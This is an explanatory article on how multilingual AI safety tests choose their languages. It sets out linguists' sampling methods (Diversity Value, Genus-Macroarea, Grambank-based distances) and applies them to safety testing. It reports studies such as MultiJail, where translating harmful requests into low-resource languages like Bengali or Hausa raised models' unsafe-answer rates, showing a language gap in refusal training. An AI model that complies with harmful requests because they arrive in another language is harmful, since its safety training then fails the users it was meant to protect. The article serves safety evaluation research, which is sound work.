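# How test languages are chosen for AI safety evaluation

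## Why does it matter which languages a safety test uses?

A large language model is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for committing fraud or making a weapon, and researchers run safety tests to see whether the training worked. Most of these tests are in English. A multilingual safety test gives a model the same harmful requests in several languages and compares the answers. The world has roughly 7,000 languages and a typical test covers about ten, so readers need to know how the testers chose those ten and how far the results apply to the rest.

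### What the test measures

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, an early multilingual safety test set. The team collected 315 harmful requests in English. Native speakers translated them all into nine other languages, and other native speakers checked a random sample of the translations, with a target pass rate of over 97%. The team then sent the requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and translated the answers into English with Google Translate. GPT-4 classified each answer as safe, unsafe, or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent).

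The result for each language is an unsafe rate, the share of a model's answers to harmful requests that the judge labels unsafe. In English, ChatGPT gave 2 unsafe answers out of 315, or 0.63%. In Bengali it gave 89, or 28.25%. The average over the nine non-English languages was 10.19%. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so these rates don't describe its current ones. But they show why the choice of languages matters, because a tester who used only English would have reported that ChatGPT almost never gave unsafe answers.

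The unsafe rate depends on which answers are included in the denominator. Deng and colleagues divide unsafe answers by all answers, including garbled ones. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) divide harmful answers by only the harmful and harmless ones, and report the share of on-topic answers separately. For GPT-4 in Hausa, they found a harmful rate of 32%, with 76% of answers on topic. Deng and colleagues' method would give a rate of about 24%. The two methods agree when the model understands the question, but they differ in languages it handles badly, because nonsensical answers lower the rate under Deng and colleagues' method.

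### Why the rate differs between languages

A model learns languages such as Bengali and Swahili during pretraining, from a large amount of text in many languages. Safety training comes afterwards, and Deng and colleagues point out that most of the work on it has focused on English. A model can therefore understand a harmful request in a language in which nobody trained it to refuse.

Published safety research also focuses mostly on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing language gap. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which 78.5% of safety datasets were only in English.

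Shen and colleagues investigated when in training the safety gap between languages appears. They tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in five languages with a lot of digital text and five with little. Before any safety training, the harmful rates were 77.4% and 80.4%, a gap of 3 points. In Meta's safety-trained version they were 35.6% and 57.0%, a gap of 21 points. Meta had not disclosed which languages its safety data covered, so the team also ran its own safety training, with examples machine-translated into the test languages. This lowered the original model's rates to 57.4% and 70.6%, which still left a gap of 13 points. They concluded that the root cause is the shortage of pretraining text, since safety training is less effective in a language the model has barely learned. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies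 and found that most of those on the transfer of safety between languages also attribute the gap to uneven pretraining.

The pattern that models are less safe in languages with less text does not hold well enough to replace testing. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 model configurations (models with particular sampling settings). Of these, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. When the team read 300 answers from such configurations, they found that the models complied in detail in English and gave short refusals in the languages with little text.

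Open models also differ in how language affects their safety. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Olmo complied with none of the English requests from one benchmark but with 13.7% of the translated ones, while Llama performed worst in English. Some recent models show no gap on some tests. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the top safety score of 1.00 both in English and across four languages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Because English is one of the four, Gemini's average drop in the other three must be larger, about 0.16. Running the test in other languages is the only way to find out whether a good English score carries over.

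Even then, one number per language mixes several things together. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them with item response theory, a statistical method in which a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty jointly determine the chance of a right answer. Here the model takes the test and a safe answer counts as right:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

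The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is the general safety of model *j*, and δ is how much better or worse that model does in language *L*. Three terms offset these: the difficulty of request *i* in English (β), the overall difficulty of the language (γ), and an extra term for that request in that language (τ). α measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones.

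A rate of 10% in Swahili could mean that the model is weak in every language, that it is weak specifically in Swahili, or that translation changed the meaning of the requests. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values.

### Why nobody tests every language

Translating MultiJail's 315 requests into every other language in the world would produce about 2.2 million translations, all of which would need checking. Testers would then have to judge as many answers for each model. For a large share of those languages, they would not find a translator to hire.

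Safety testing can become hard to staff at just ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, tested two models in ten languages. The exercise turned about 700 English prompts into over 6,000 new translations, but for some languages the partners completed only part of the set. Most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, and the published results rest on a single run per language. If a group of governments runs short of annotators at ten languages, a university team will not reach a hundred through effort alone.

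Testers save money where they can, usually by relying less on human judges. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge because human evaluation was costly. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that only 4 of 42 studies relied on human judges alone, and they suspect cost and complexity are the reason. An automatic judge is cheap, but people who read Telugu still have to check that it can judge answers in Telugu. Vij and colleagues concluded that their own automatic judge still needed human oversight, especially for subtle harms.

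### Universe, frame and sample

Linguists have had the same problem for decades, because they want to describe human language in general but cannot study all 7,000 languages. *Sampling for variety* (Miestamo, Bakker and Arppe, 2016) uses three helpful terms that the linguist Alan Bell introduced in 1978. The universe is the whole class of things under investigation, the frame is the means of access to that class, and the sample is the set of things actually observed.

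*A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to language technology, where the universe is usually every language to which developers claim their technology generalises. It distinguishes between a catalogue frame, which holds the languages researchers know about (for the paper's purposes, those with a recorded grammatical description), and a corpus frame, which holds the languages with usable datasets. Safety testers mostly work from a small corpus frame. Krasnodębska and colleagues counted 111 distinct languages across all the datasets in their review, under 2% of the world's total.

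Suppose a company offers a model worldwide and can find translators and reviewers for 60 languages. It tests the model in ten of them and finds an average unsafe rate of 2%. The universe is all the languages in which people might write to the model, up to 7,000. The frame is the 60 languages with translators and reviewers, and the sample is the ten tested.

The company can safely say that the rate was 2% in the ten languages. It may also infer that the model is about as safe in the other 50 languages of the frame, but whether that holds depends on how it picked the ten. If the company then announces that the model is safe for users around the world, it is making a claim about the whole universe of 7,000 languages. No method of picking from the 60 can support that claim, because the other 6,940 languages had no chance of being selected. They are also unlikely to resemble the 60. Languages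 tend to be missing from the frame because they have little text and few trained translators, and scarce text is one of the suspected causes of unsafe answers.

Suppose the true unsafe rate is 2% in the 60 tested languages and 20% in all the others. The average over all 7,000 languages is then nearly 20%, almost ten times the published figure. But if 95% of users write in one of the 60, the average over users is only 2.9%. Both averages correctly describe how safe the model is worldwide, so a company that has not said whether it is measuring across languages or users can choose the one it prefers.

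Even without a press release, a safety test can be taken to cover languages it didn't include. Yong and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3, which testers probed for unsafe behaviour in eight languages. Other developers then adapted the model to languages outside the test, such as Indonesian, without anyone making a false statement. English-only research has a similar but less obvious problem. About half of the English-only papers that Yong and colleagues reviewed never name the language they studied, which leaves readers to assume that the findings hold for language models in general.

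### Sorting the list before drawing from it

A company choosing ten languages to test usually takes a convenience sample, meaning languages for which data or staff are at hand. The safety institutes' joint exercise did this in good part. Vij and colleagues explain that its ten languages were meant to range from higher-resourced (with much digital text and data) to lower-resourced (with little), and that the institutes had native fluency and expertise in them. They call their findings indicative. A convenience sample gives no grounds for extending the results to other languages, because whatever made a language easy to include, such as a large technology sector, may also have improved the model's behaviour in it.

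Drawing languages at random from the full list gives each one the same chance, regardless of who is on staff. But even a properly random sample of ten can be lopsided toward large families. Ploeger and colleagues note that the Niger-Congo family contains more than 1,000 languages, while Basque is the only member of its family. One language in seven is Niger-Congo, so ten random draws will include two or more Niger-Congo languages about 43% of the time, and three or more about 16% of the time. Basque will appear in one such sample in 700, on average. Miestamo and colleagues object that a family's size is an accident of history and should not by itself decide whether the family gets into the sample.

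The problem is worse when some language groups have many more languages in the frame than others. If 30 of the company's 60 languages are Indo-European, the family of English, Russian and Hindi, a random sample of ten will contain five of them on average. A group with only five languages in the frame will be missing from about four in ten such samples.

In stratified sampling, the tester first divides the frame into groups called strata, for instance by language family, region, script or level of digital resources, and then draws languages at random within each stratum. This prevents any group from being left out or crowding out the others by chance. The company could divide its 60 languages into five strata and take two from each. The number of languages to draw from each stratum depends on the purpose of the sample. Linguists use probability samples to estimate how common something is,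 and variety samples to include as many different kinds of language as possible.

Stratifying languages helps to the extent that languages within a stratum behave more alike than languages in different strata. Linguists have good reasons to expect related and neighbouring languages to have similar grammar, but whether models also behave similarly on safety in those languages is much less settled. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave models identical prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found that the safety judgements agreed across languages in 12.8% of cases. A company that tested only one of those languages would have had little basis for assuming the result held for the other eleven. Testing at least two languages from each stratum costs more, but it lets the company check whether their results agree.

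## How do linguists choose a sample of languages?

Typologists are linguists who compare languages from around the world to learn what they share and how much they can differ. Since Alan Bell's 1978 paper, they have developed explicit rules for choosing which languages to study. The rules differ for probability samples and variety samples.

### What the two aims require

A typologist who wants to know what share of languages sort their nouns into genders, as Spanish does with masculine and feminine, needs a probability sample, in which the languages are as independent of one another as possible. Spanish, Portuguese and Italian all inherited gender from Latin, so they are not three independent cases. Neighbouring languages may not be independent either, because they borrow features from each other.

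If the typologist instead wants to find every way of forming a negative sentence, including ways that only a handful of languages use, a variety sample is the right choice. Related languages tend to add less that is new to such a sample, but they do no direct harm.

A larger variety sample is always better, because it is more likely to include rare types. Suppose 1% of languages have some unusual construction. A random sample of 10 languages has about a 10% chance of including at least one language with that construction. With 100 languages the chance is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%.

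A larger probability sample is harder to keep independent. The classification that Miestamo and colleagues use has 215 families, so any sample of more than 215 languages must include at least two from the same family. Contact between neighbouring languages causes dependence in much smaller samples. In 1989 the linguist Revere Perkins recommended around a hundred languages for most purposes, as a compromise between covering the world and keeping the languages independent.

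Some linguists doubt that variety samples need rules. Himmelmann argued in 2000 that sampling matters little to researchers who aren't interested in frequencies. Miestamo and colleagues reply that, of two samples of the same size, the one with fewer connections between its languages will probably show more variety. They want even small pilot studies to be balanced, because an untested hypothesis from an unbalanced pilot may come to be treated as a scientific result.

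Safety testers have the same two aims. They need something like a probability sample to estimate a model's average unsafe rate across languages, and a variety sample to find the languages in which it fails worst. Ten languages is a small sample for either purpose. If a model fails badly in 10% of languages, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 35% of the time.

### Families, genera and macroareas

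To keep a sample's languages independent or varied, typologists need to know which are related and which are neighbours. They mostly use three groupings. A family is the widest group of related languages that specialists generally accept, such as Indo-European. A genus is a smaller group whose members share an ancestor at most 3,500 to 4,000 years old. Indo-European includes the genera Germanic, Romance and Slavic. A macroarea is a continent-sized region whose languages resemble each other somewhat, through old contact or very distant kinship.

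Matthew Dryer introduced the genus and the macroarea as sampling units in 1989. In many parts of the world, the genus is the largest group whose members are related beyond dispute. Specialists disagree most about the oldest relationships, especially in Australia, New Guinea and South America, where many languages are little studied. Genera are similar in age everywhere, so a genus in New Guinea is roughly comparable to one in Europe.

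Dryer used these units to test claims about language in general. He counted genera instead of languages, and accepted a pattern as universal only if most genera in every macroarea preferred it. Suppose that in one macroarea 60 languages put the object before the verb and 40 put it after. If the 60 come from only four genera, with 50 of them in a single genus, and the 40 come from twelve, then Dryer would count the second order as more common. The 50 languages in the large genus may all have inherited their order from one ancestor.

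Both units have weaknesses. Dryer admits that nobody has a mechanical test for what counts as a genus, so his list depends on expert judgement. He defined his macroareas partly by shared grammar, so using them to study grammar is circular. In 2014, Harald Hammarström and Mark Donohue proposed a different set of six macroareas based only on geography, which the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) has since adopted. WALS is a public database in which linguists have recorded grammatical features of about 2,600 languages.

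A worldwide sample supports statements about languages in general, while a researcher who wants to say something about Germanic should study several Germanic languages. People often ask whether the language picked from a genus represents it well, for example whether English can stand for Germanic, but Miestamo and colleagues call this a misunderstanding of sampling. Similarly, the result for the only African language in a safety test can contribute to a worldwide average, but it is weak evidence about the other languages of Africa.

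### Why proportional samples leave out small families

The most obvious way to sample languages is in proportion to family size, so that a family with twice as many languages gets twice as many places. Tomlin did roughly this in 1986, allocating places by group when he chose a subsample of 402 languages from the 1,063 for which he had word-order data.

A sample of 402 has one place for about every 17 of the world's languages, so a family of five languages would get less than a third of a place. Tomlin dealt with this by combining small groups, which left many of them out. Joan Bybee and colleagues had a similar problem in 1994. Their classification had 55 groups that were either families of at most 20 languages or isolates, meaning languages with no known relatives, such as Basque. Together, these groups got two of the sample's 94 places.

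Miestamo and colleagues consider Tomlin's method unsuitable for finding variety, though they accept that it may reflect today's languages quite well. Typologists often want to generalise about every possible human language, including those that disappeared without a trace. Co-author Dik Bakker has roughly estimated that 233,000 languages died out or turned into new ones over the past 40,000 years. The team therefore objects to basing a family's share of the sample on its present size.

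This objection matters less for safety testing, because testers usually make claims about languages that people use now. Proportional allocation is reasonable if the claim is about an average over living languages, since a family of 1,000 languages should then count for more than a family of one. Proportional allocation works badly for finding unusual failures, because a few big families take up most of the sample.

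### The Diversity Value method

In 1993, Jan Rijkhoff, Dik Bakker and colleagues proposed a way of allocating places in a sample among language families that does not depend on the number of languages in each family. Rijkhoff and Bakker developed the method further in *Language sampling* (1998). They calculate a Diversity Value for each family from the branching of its family tree. A family that has split into many branches gets a high value. Splits near the top of the tree count for more than later ones, because they assume that languages whose ancestors separated long ago have had more time to become different.

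Brigada Villa (2025), in *MakeItSample*, presents software for drawing such samples and gives the calculation as follows:

$$C_i = C_{i-1} + (N_i - N_{i-1}) \times \frac{L-(i-1)}{L}, \qquad DV = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} C_i$$

Here *N* is the number of groups at level *i* of the tree. The family itself is level 0, so *N*₀ is 1. *L* is the number of levels in the deepest tree under comparison, and *D* is the number of levels in the family's own tree. At each level, the formula multiplies the number of new branches by a weight that shrinks further down the tree, then adds the result to a running total *C*, which starts at *C*₀ = 0. The Diversity Value is the average of these totals. An early split counts more because it has a larger weight and stays in every later total. An isolate has no branches, so it gets a value of 1 by convention.

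In an invented example, family A has 40 languages and split early into four branches, each of which later split into two. Family B has 400 languages and split early into two branches, each of which later split into four. Both families have eight groups at the level just above individual languages.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 40 | 400 |
| Groups at level 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Groups at level 2 | 8 | 8 |
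| *C*₁ | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| *C*₂ | 3 + 4 × ½ = 5 | 1 + 6 × ½ = 4 |
| Diversity Value | (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 | (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 |

Family A has the higher value despite having a tenth as many languages, because more of its splits are old.

Linguists then divide the sample's places among the language families. If there are as many places as families, each family gets one. If there are fewer places, the Diversity Values determine each family's chance of being included. If there are more, the values determine how many languages each family contributes.

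Suppose the world consisted of families A and B and one isolate, and a linguist wanted a sample of 16 languages. Each family and the isolate get one place, which leaves 13. The isolate has no other languages, so A and B share the 13 in the ratio 4 to 2.5, and A gets eight and B five. The sample then contains the isolate, nine languages from A and six from B. Brigada Villa's software draws the 13 places at random with the values 4 and 2.5 as weights, so it would produce these numbers on average. If places were allocated in proportion to the number of languages, B would get 15, A one and the isolate none.

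The linguist then divides each family's places among its branches and their subgroups, again according to Diversity Value. Family B's two branches have equal values, so each gets three of the six places. Each branch has four subgroups, three of which get a place. Family A's nine places are enough to cover all eight of its subgroups. Finally, the linguist picks languages at random within the chosen subgroups.

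Anyone who uses the software should check whether it counts individual languages as a level of the tree. Miestamo and colleagues, who include one of the method's inventors, say that the calculation disregards the number of languages, and the example above follows them. Brigada Villa's worked example counts the languages as the lowest level. Counting them raises the value of family A to 8.3 and that of family B to 47.2, because B's 400 languages outweigh everything else in the calculation. Family B would then get most of the sample, which the method was meant to prevent.

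A more general problem is that linguists disagree about family trees. Rijkhoff and Bakker compared two versions of a 200-language sample, one based on Merritt Ruhlen's classification and the other on *Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages. "Amerind", a disputed grouping of most of the indigenous languages of the Americas, got 42 places under Ruhlen's classification and 67 under *Ethnologue*'s. The Australian languages got 16 and 9 respectively, and Afro-Asiatic, the family of Arabic and Hausa, got 13 and 8.

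Even within a single catalogue, a well-studied family can look more diverse than it is, because specialists have divided it more finely. In *Ethnologue*, the small group around German has four levels below it, as many as the whole Uralic family, which includes Finnish and Hungarian and is probably 5,000 to 7,000 years old. Linguists could correct for this by weighting each split by its age, but nobody has dates for all the splits in every family.

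### The Genus-Macroarea method

Matti Miestamo developed the Genus-Macroarea method in 2003 and 2005, partly to avoid these problems. It uses the genus instead of the detailed tree and, unlike the Diversity Value method, also balances regions.

In the simplest form of sampling by genus, the linguist takes one language from every genus. The WALS list has 521 genera, so the full sample would have 521 languages. If the first language picked from a genus has no adequate description, the linguist tries another, and leaves the genus out if none of its languages has one.

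For a smaller sample, the linguist fixes the size in advance and allocates places to each macroarea according to its share of the world's genera. Africa has 74 of the 521 genera, or 14.2%, so it gets seven places in a sample of 50 and 14 in a sample of 100. Within each macroarea, the linguist picks a genus at random and then a language from it. The linguist doesn't return to a family until every other family in the macroarea is represented, or take a second language from a genus until every genus is represented. Africa has eight families in this classification, so its seven languages in the sample of 50 all come from different families. In the sample of 100, some families have to supply three languages because four of the eight contain only one genus.

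The method's weak point is the count of genera, which depends on expert judgement about where one genus ends and another begins. Revisions to the list change the allocation. In an earlier WALS list, Australia and New Guinea had 134 of 475 genera (28%), so a ten-language sample based on that list would take about three languages from there. This is sensible for a study of grammar, since the region has so many separate lineages. But most of those languages have few speakers, and a safety tester would have trouble finding translators for them.

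### When some languages are better described than others

Linguists can only include languages that somebody has described well enough. For his study of negation, Miestamo found usable sources for 239 of the 412 genera then listed. He covered 97% of the genera in Eurasia but only 43% in Australia and New Guinea and 44% in South America.

An uneven sample like this can still show a lot of variety, but frequencies calculated from it overrepresent the well-described regions. To correct this, Miestamo proposes reducing every macroarea to the coverage of the least-covered one. Miestamo and colleagues demonstrate the method with WALS data on word order, which cover 1,228 languages from 378 genera. South America has the lowest coverage, with 59% of its genera, so they keep 59% of the genera in each of the other macroareas.

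| Macroarea | Genera listed | Genera with data | Genera kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 70 | 67 | 41 |
| Eurasia | 39 | 38 | 23 |
| Southeast Asia and Oceania | 45 | 39 | 27 |
| Australia and New Guinea | 134 | 105 | 79 |
| North America | 92 | 73 | 54 |
| South America | 95 | 56 | 56 |
| Total | 475 | 378 | 280 |

The revised version of Miestamo's method removes genera from whichever family has the most left. In Eurasia, this reduces Indo-European from ten genera to two. The original version had no such rule, and Miestamo's sample kept four Indo-European languages while losing Ainu and Yukaghir, which have few or no known relatives.

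Balancing the sample makes the regions comparable, but the linguist has to discard data on 98 genera. Balancing also can't correct for genera that are missing from the list. WALS lists only genera with at least one language in the database, and the list is incomplete for South America and New Guinea in particular. The true coverage of South America is therefore below 59%.

A shortage of descriptions does not explain all of the imbalance. In *Sampling and genealogical coverage in WALS* (2009), Hammarström compared two WALS samples with a database of the language families that were described well enough to include. The core sample of 200 languages, which appears on almost all the atlas's maps, had far too many Eurasian languages and too few South American and Papuan ones (Papuan languages are the non-Austronesian languages of New Guinea and nearby islands). The largest sample, with 1,370 languages,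 had too many North American languages and again too few South American and Papuan ones. He concluded that researchers can't straightforwardly use statistics from these samples to infer how features are distributed.

A safety tester might blame a narrow language list on a lack of translators or data. Hammarström's comparison separates the languages that researchers could not include from those they could have included but didn't. A tester can make the same check by comparing the languages in the test with all those for which translators were available.

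### Which method finds more variety?

Miestamo and colleagues compared the two methods in a computer simulation. They used 141 grammatical features from WALS, most of which have between two and nine possible values. For each feature, they drew ten samples at each of 18 sizes, from 50 to 900 languages, which gave 25,380 samples per method. They measured what share of a feature's values appeared in each sample and how often a sample contained all of them.

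Both methods did significantly better than random draws without strata at every sample size. The random draws came from the shortest of the language lists in the simulation, which if anything improved their results. The team expects that convenience samples, which typologists often use, would have done even worse.

The difference between the two methods was smaller and depended on sample size. With family trees from *Ethnologue*, the Diversity Value method found a significantly larger share of the values in samples of up to 350 languages, while the Genus-Macroarea method did better at 700 and from 800 to 900. With trees from Glottolog, another catalogue, which groups languages into families more cautiously, the Diversity Value method did better only at 50 and 100 languages, and the Genus-Macroarea method did better from 450 upwards. The choice of catalogue made at least as much difference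 as the choice of method.

The team had expected balancing regions to help, and could not explain why it gave no advantage in small samples. Perhaps the number of genera overstates the variety in places like New Guinea, where unrelated languages have grown more alike through contact. A future version could set each macroarea's share of the sample by how much the grammars of its languages differ.

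The simulation is a limited guide for safety testers because its smallest sample was 50 languages, about five times as many as a typical safety test includes, and it measured variety in grammar rather than in how safely models answer.

### Correcting for relatives afterwards

Some typologists now prefer to use every language they have data on and account for the dependence between languages in the analysis. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker (2021) tried this on 778 languages in *Inclusive sampling and bias control in language typology*. They asked whether languages that put the object before the verb also prefer suffixes to prefixes, as earlier studies had found.

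They fitted three main statistical models to the same data. One ignored connections between the languages. Another made a simple adjustment for each family and macroarea. Their preferred model included the whole family tree and each language's latitude and longitude, so that Spanish counted as closer to Catalan than to Italian, and closer to Italian than to German. In predicting which of five categories of prefixing or suffixing a language belonged to, the preferred model was right 50% of the time, the model with the simple adjustment 47%, and the model without adjustment 20%.

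In the preferred model, the link between word order and suffixes was weak enough to be due to chance. The two simpler models made it look more certain than it was. The team also added ten extra copies of each of ten Indo-European languages to the data to see whether a lopsided sample would distort the results. The estimates from both models with adjustments hardly changed.

In *Phenomenon-based language sampling*, Miestamo (2025) writes that such techniques have made probability sampling "more or less obsolete" in typology, but that variety sampling remains relevant. In *The value of replication*, Dryer (2025) welcomes the more sophisticated statistics but says it is often unclear whether researchers have applied them correctly or controlled adequately for ancestry and geography.

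Statistical correction also can't replace missing evidence. A statistical model can give less weight to the tenth Romance language, but if the data contain nothing from New Guinea, its estimates for New Guinea have to come from languages elsewhere. Safety testers with results from only ten languages also have far too little data to separate the effect of ancestry from that of location, so they have to choose the languages carefully at the start because they can't correct a lopsided sample afterwards.

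### Choosing languages because they have the feature

For some questions, a worldwide sample would waste most of the effort. In languages with vowel harmony, such as Turkish, the vowels within a word have to match in certain ways. Vowel harmony is very common in northern Eurasia and large parts of Africa. A linguist studying how it works would learn little from the many languages without it.

In what Miestamo calls phenomenon-based sampling, researchers choose languages already known to have the feature they are studying. The universe is every language that has the feature, whether or not anyone has noticed it, and the frame is the languages where researchers have reported it and data are available. In one of his examples, Olthof and colleagues studied noun incorporation, in which a noun becomes part of the verb, roughly as in "to babysit". They started with about 250 languages reported to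 have it, in 82 families, and chose 50 that had good data and came from different families.

Some researchers call their own sample of this kind a convenience sample. He objects to the term because they search the literature and apply criteria. The main risk is that they will miss languages in which nobody has yet noticed the feature. They also can't use the sample to estimate how common the feature is, because they chose every language for having it.

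Safety testers do something similar when they choose languages because models have already given unsafe answers in them. Such a test is useful for studying how the failures happen, but its average rate of unsafe answers will probably be higher than the rate across all languages.

Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a broad sample. For a study of middle voice, a type of verb marking, Inglese first examined a variety sample of 400 languages and found it in 105. He then added 24 more languages known to have it and studied all 129 in detail to see how it works. The original 400 languages give an idea of how widespread the marking is. A safety tester could likewise run a short test in many languages, then a longer one in those with the most unsafe answers. The tester would calculate the average rate of unsafe answers only from the short test.

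## Can languages be picked by their grammar instead of their family?

Researchers who build language technology often call their test languages "typologically diverse", meaning that the languages differ widely in structure. The label suggests that results from those languages will hold for many others. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, surveyed papers that use the label and found that it has no agreed meaning. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the research field behind language technology.)

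### What researchers mean by "typologically diverse"

The team searched the titles and abstracts of papers in the field's main archive and at several large AI conferences and found 194 papers, of which 110 claimed that their own set of languages was typologically diverse. Four of the 110 never named the languages. The others used between 2 and 90 languages, with a median of 11, about as many as a typical multilingual safety test covers.

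Together, the papers heavily favoured European languages. English appeared in 63 of them, German in 60, Russian in 58 and Finnish in 57, while no language from the Americas appeared in more than ten. Many papers gave no reason for calling their languages diverse. Some counted language families, and others pointed to grammatical features. Most that gave a reason described how diverse the finished sample was but not how they had chosen it.

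To compare the samples, the team used lang2vec, a tool that scores the difference between two languages' sentence structure from 0 to 1. Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. The average distance between the languages in a sample was 0.64 across the survey, but small samples varied a lot. The lowest and highest averages came from two papers that each claimed typological diversity for their three languages. The first used English, French and Spanish, and the second used North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh.

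Adding languages did not reliably make a sample more diverse. Researchers tend to add languages that already have data, and these are often similar to the ones they started with. MKQA, a question-answering dataset, covers 25 languages, but some are similar, such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, or Spanish and Portuguese. Its average distance is 0.61, slightly below the average for the survey.

A lopsided sample can also distort the average score. In one task from XTREME-R, a popular collection of multilingual tests, 10 of the 11 languages rely strongly on suffixes. The language model XLM-R averaged 47.86 points on those ten and scored 24.60 on the eleventh. Its average across all 11 languages is 45.75, but giving the two types of language equal weight lowers it to 36.23. The lower figure isn't necessarily a better estimate, because half of it depends on a single language. But a reader who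 saw only the 45.75 would not know that all but one of the languages tested were strongly suffixing.

### An index that came after the choice

Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020) were one of the few teams to say which kind of sample they wanted, in *XCOPA*, a test of reasoning about cause and effect in 11 languages. They argued that languages with a lot of digital text tend to come from the same few families and regions, so a test on those languages overestimates how well a model will do in others. They therefore wanted a variety sample, and they proposed three measures of how varied a sample is.

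The family index is the number of families divided by the number of languages. The typology index uses 103 yes-or-no grammatical features and measures how evenly the sample divides on each one, using a quantity called entropy:

$$H = -\big[\,p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here *p* is the share of languages that have the feature. The entropy is 0 if all or none of the languages have the feature, and 1 if half do. With five languages, a split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97. The typology index is the average entropy over all the features. The geography index is the entropy of the sample's distribution over six macroareas.

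| Dataset | Typology | Family | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| TyDiQA | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| XNLI | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| XQuAD | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0 |
| MLQA | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0 |
| PAWS-X | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0 |

Counting language families is a poor guide to how much grammatical variety a sample contains. Every language in XCOPA comes from a different family, while XNLI has only one family for every two languages, yet their typology indices are nearly the same. MLQA has more families per language than XNLI but a lower typology index.

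XCOPA is well short of geographically balanced, with seven of its eleven languages coming from Eurasia. Its published geography score of 1.67 looks almost perfect because the paper gives the highest possible value as ln 6, about 1.79. But calculating the index from the list of languages gives 1.67 with base-2 logarithms and 1.16 with natural logarithms. The published figures therefore have a maximum of log₂ 6, or 2.58.

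Ponti and colleagues write that their sample "aims at maximising these indices", but they describe no procedure for choosing the languages. Ploeger and colleagues conclude that Ponti's team seems to have measured the diversity only after choosing them. An index calculated then can show that one finished sample is more varied than another, but it doesn't help a tester choose languages. Nobody can recalculate the Ponti team's index exactly either, because their paper doesn't name the 103 features.

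### Related languages can have different grammar

Ploeger's team later developed a method for choosing languages by their grammar. They released it in 2024 and published it in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026. The method uses Grambank, a public database in which linguists have recorded up to 195 grammatical features for 2,467 languages and dialects. Most of the features are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a language has articles like "the" and "a".

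Ploeger and colleagues used Grambank to check whether a language's family is a good proxy for its grammar. For each language, they looked for the one that shared the most grammatical feature values with it. In 32.42% of cases, the closest match belonged to a different family. In most of the 25 largest families, two languages from the same family shared less than 60% of their feature values on average.

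One reason to pick languages by grammar instead of family is that related languages can lose their similarities within a few thousand years of losing contact. Belonging to the same family also doesn't show how close two languages are. Dutch, German and Hindi are all Indo-European, but Dutch is much closer to German than to Hindi. If a tester picks one Indo-European language at random, the makeup of the sample depends on which one it is. Creoles such as Haitian Creole are hard to place in a family tree, so some typologists leave them out of their samples.

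Family is still a useful but rough guide to grammar, despite the 32% figure. In the other 68% of cases, the closest match was a relative. That is far more often than chance would produce, since no family contains close to 68% of the world's languages. The 32% also includes every isolate, because a language without relatives can only match one from another family.

Typologists have a good reason to accept family as a rough guide to grammar. If they chose languages for their word order and then studied word order, their results would partly reflect their own choices. Safety testers can choose languages by grammar without this problem because they are studying how a model answers.

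### Turning grammar into a distance

The framework represents each language as a list of feature values, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It then calculates the distance between every two languages, *l* and *l′*:

$$\text{dist}(l,l') = \sqrt{\frac{d}{|s|}\sum_{f\in s}\big(V(l)_f - V(l')_f\big)^2}$$

*V*(*l*)_f is the value of feature *f* in language *l*, *d* is the total number of features, and *s* is the set of features that linguists have recorded for both languages. Each squared difference is 1 if the languages differ on a feature and 0 if they agree, so the sum is the number of differences.

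The fraction in front corrects for missing data. Suppose there are 200 features, linguists have recorded 150 of them for both languages, and the languages differ on 48. Multiplying 48 by 200/150 gives 64, and the square root of 64 is 8. Without the correction, the distance would be 6.9. Poorly described languages would then look closer to every other language than they are, because there are fewer features to compare.

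The correction assumes that the two languages differ just as often on unrecorded features as on recorded ones. The assumption is riskier when more data are missing, so the team removed languages with more than 25% of their features unrecorded.

### MaxSum and MaxMin

Once the distances are known, a tester needs a rule for choosing the languages. There are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 20 languages from 2,000, and no known method finds the best set efficiently. The framework therefore builds the sample one language at a time, using one of two rules.

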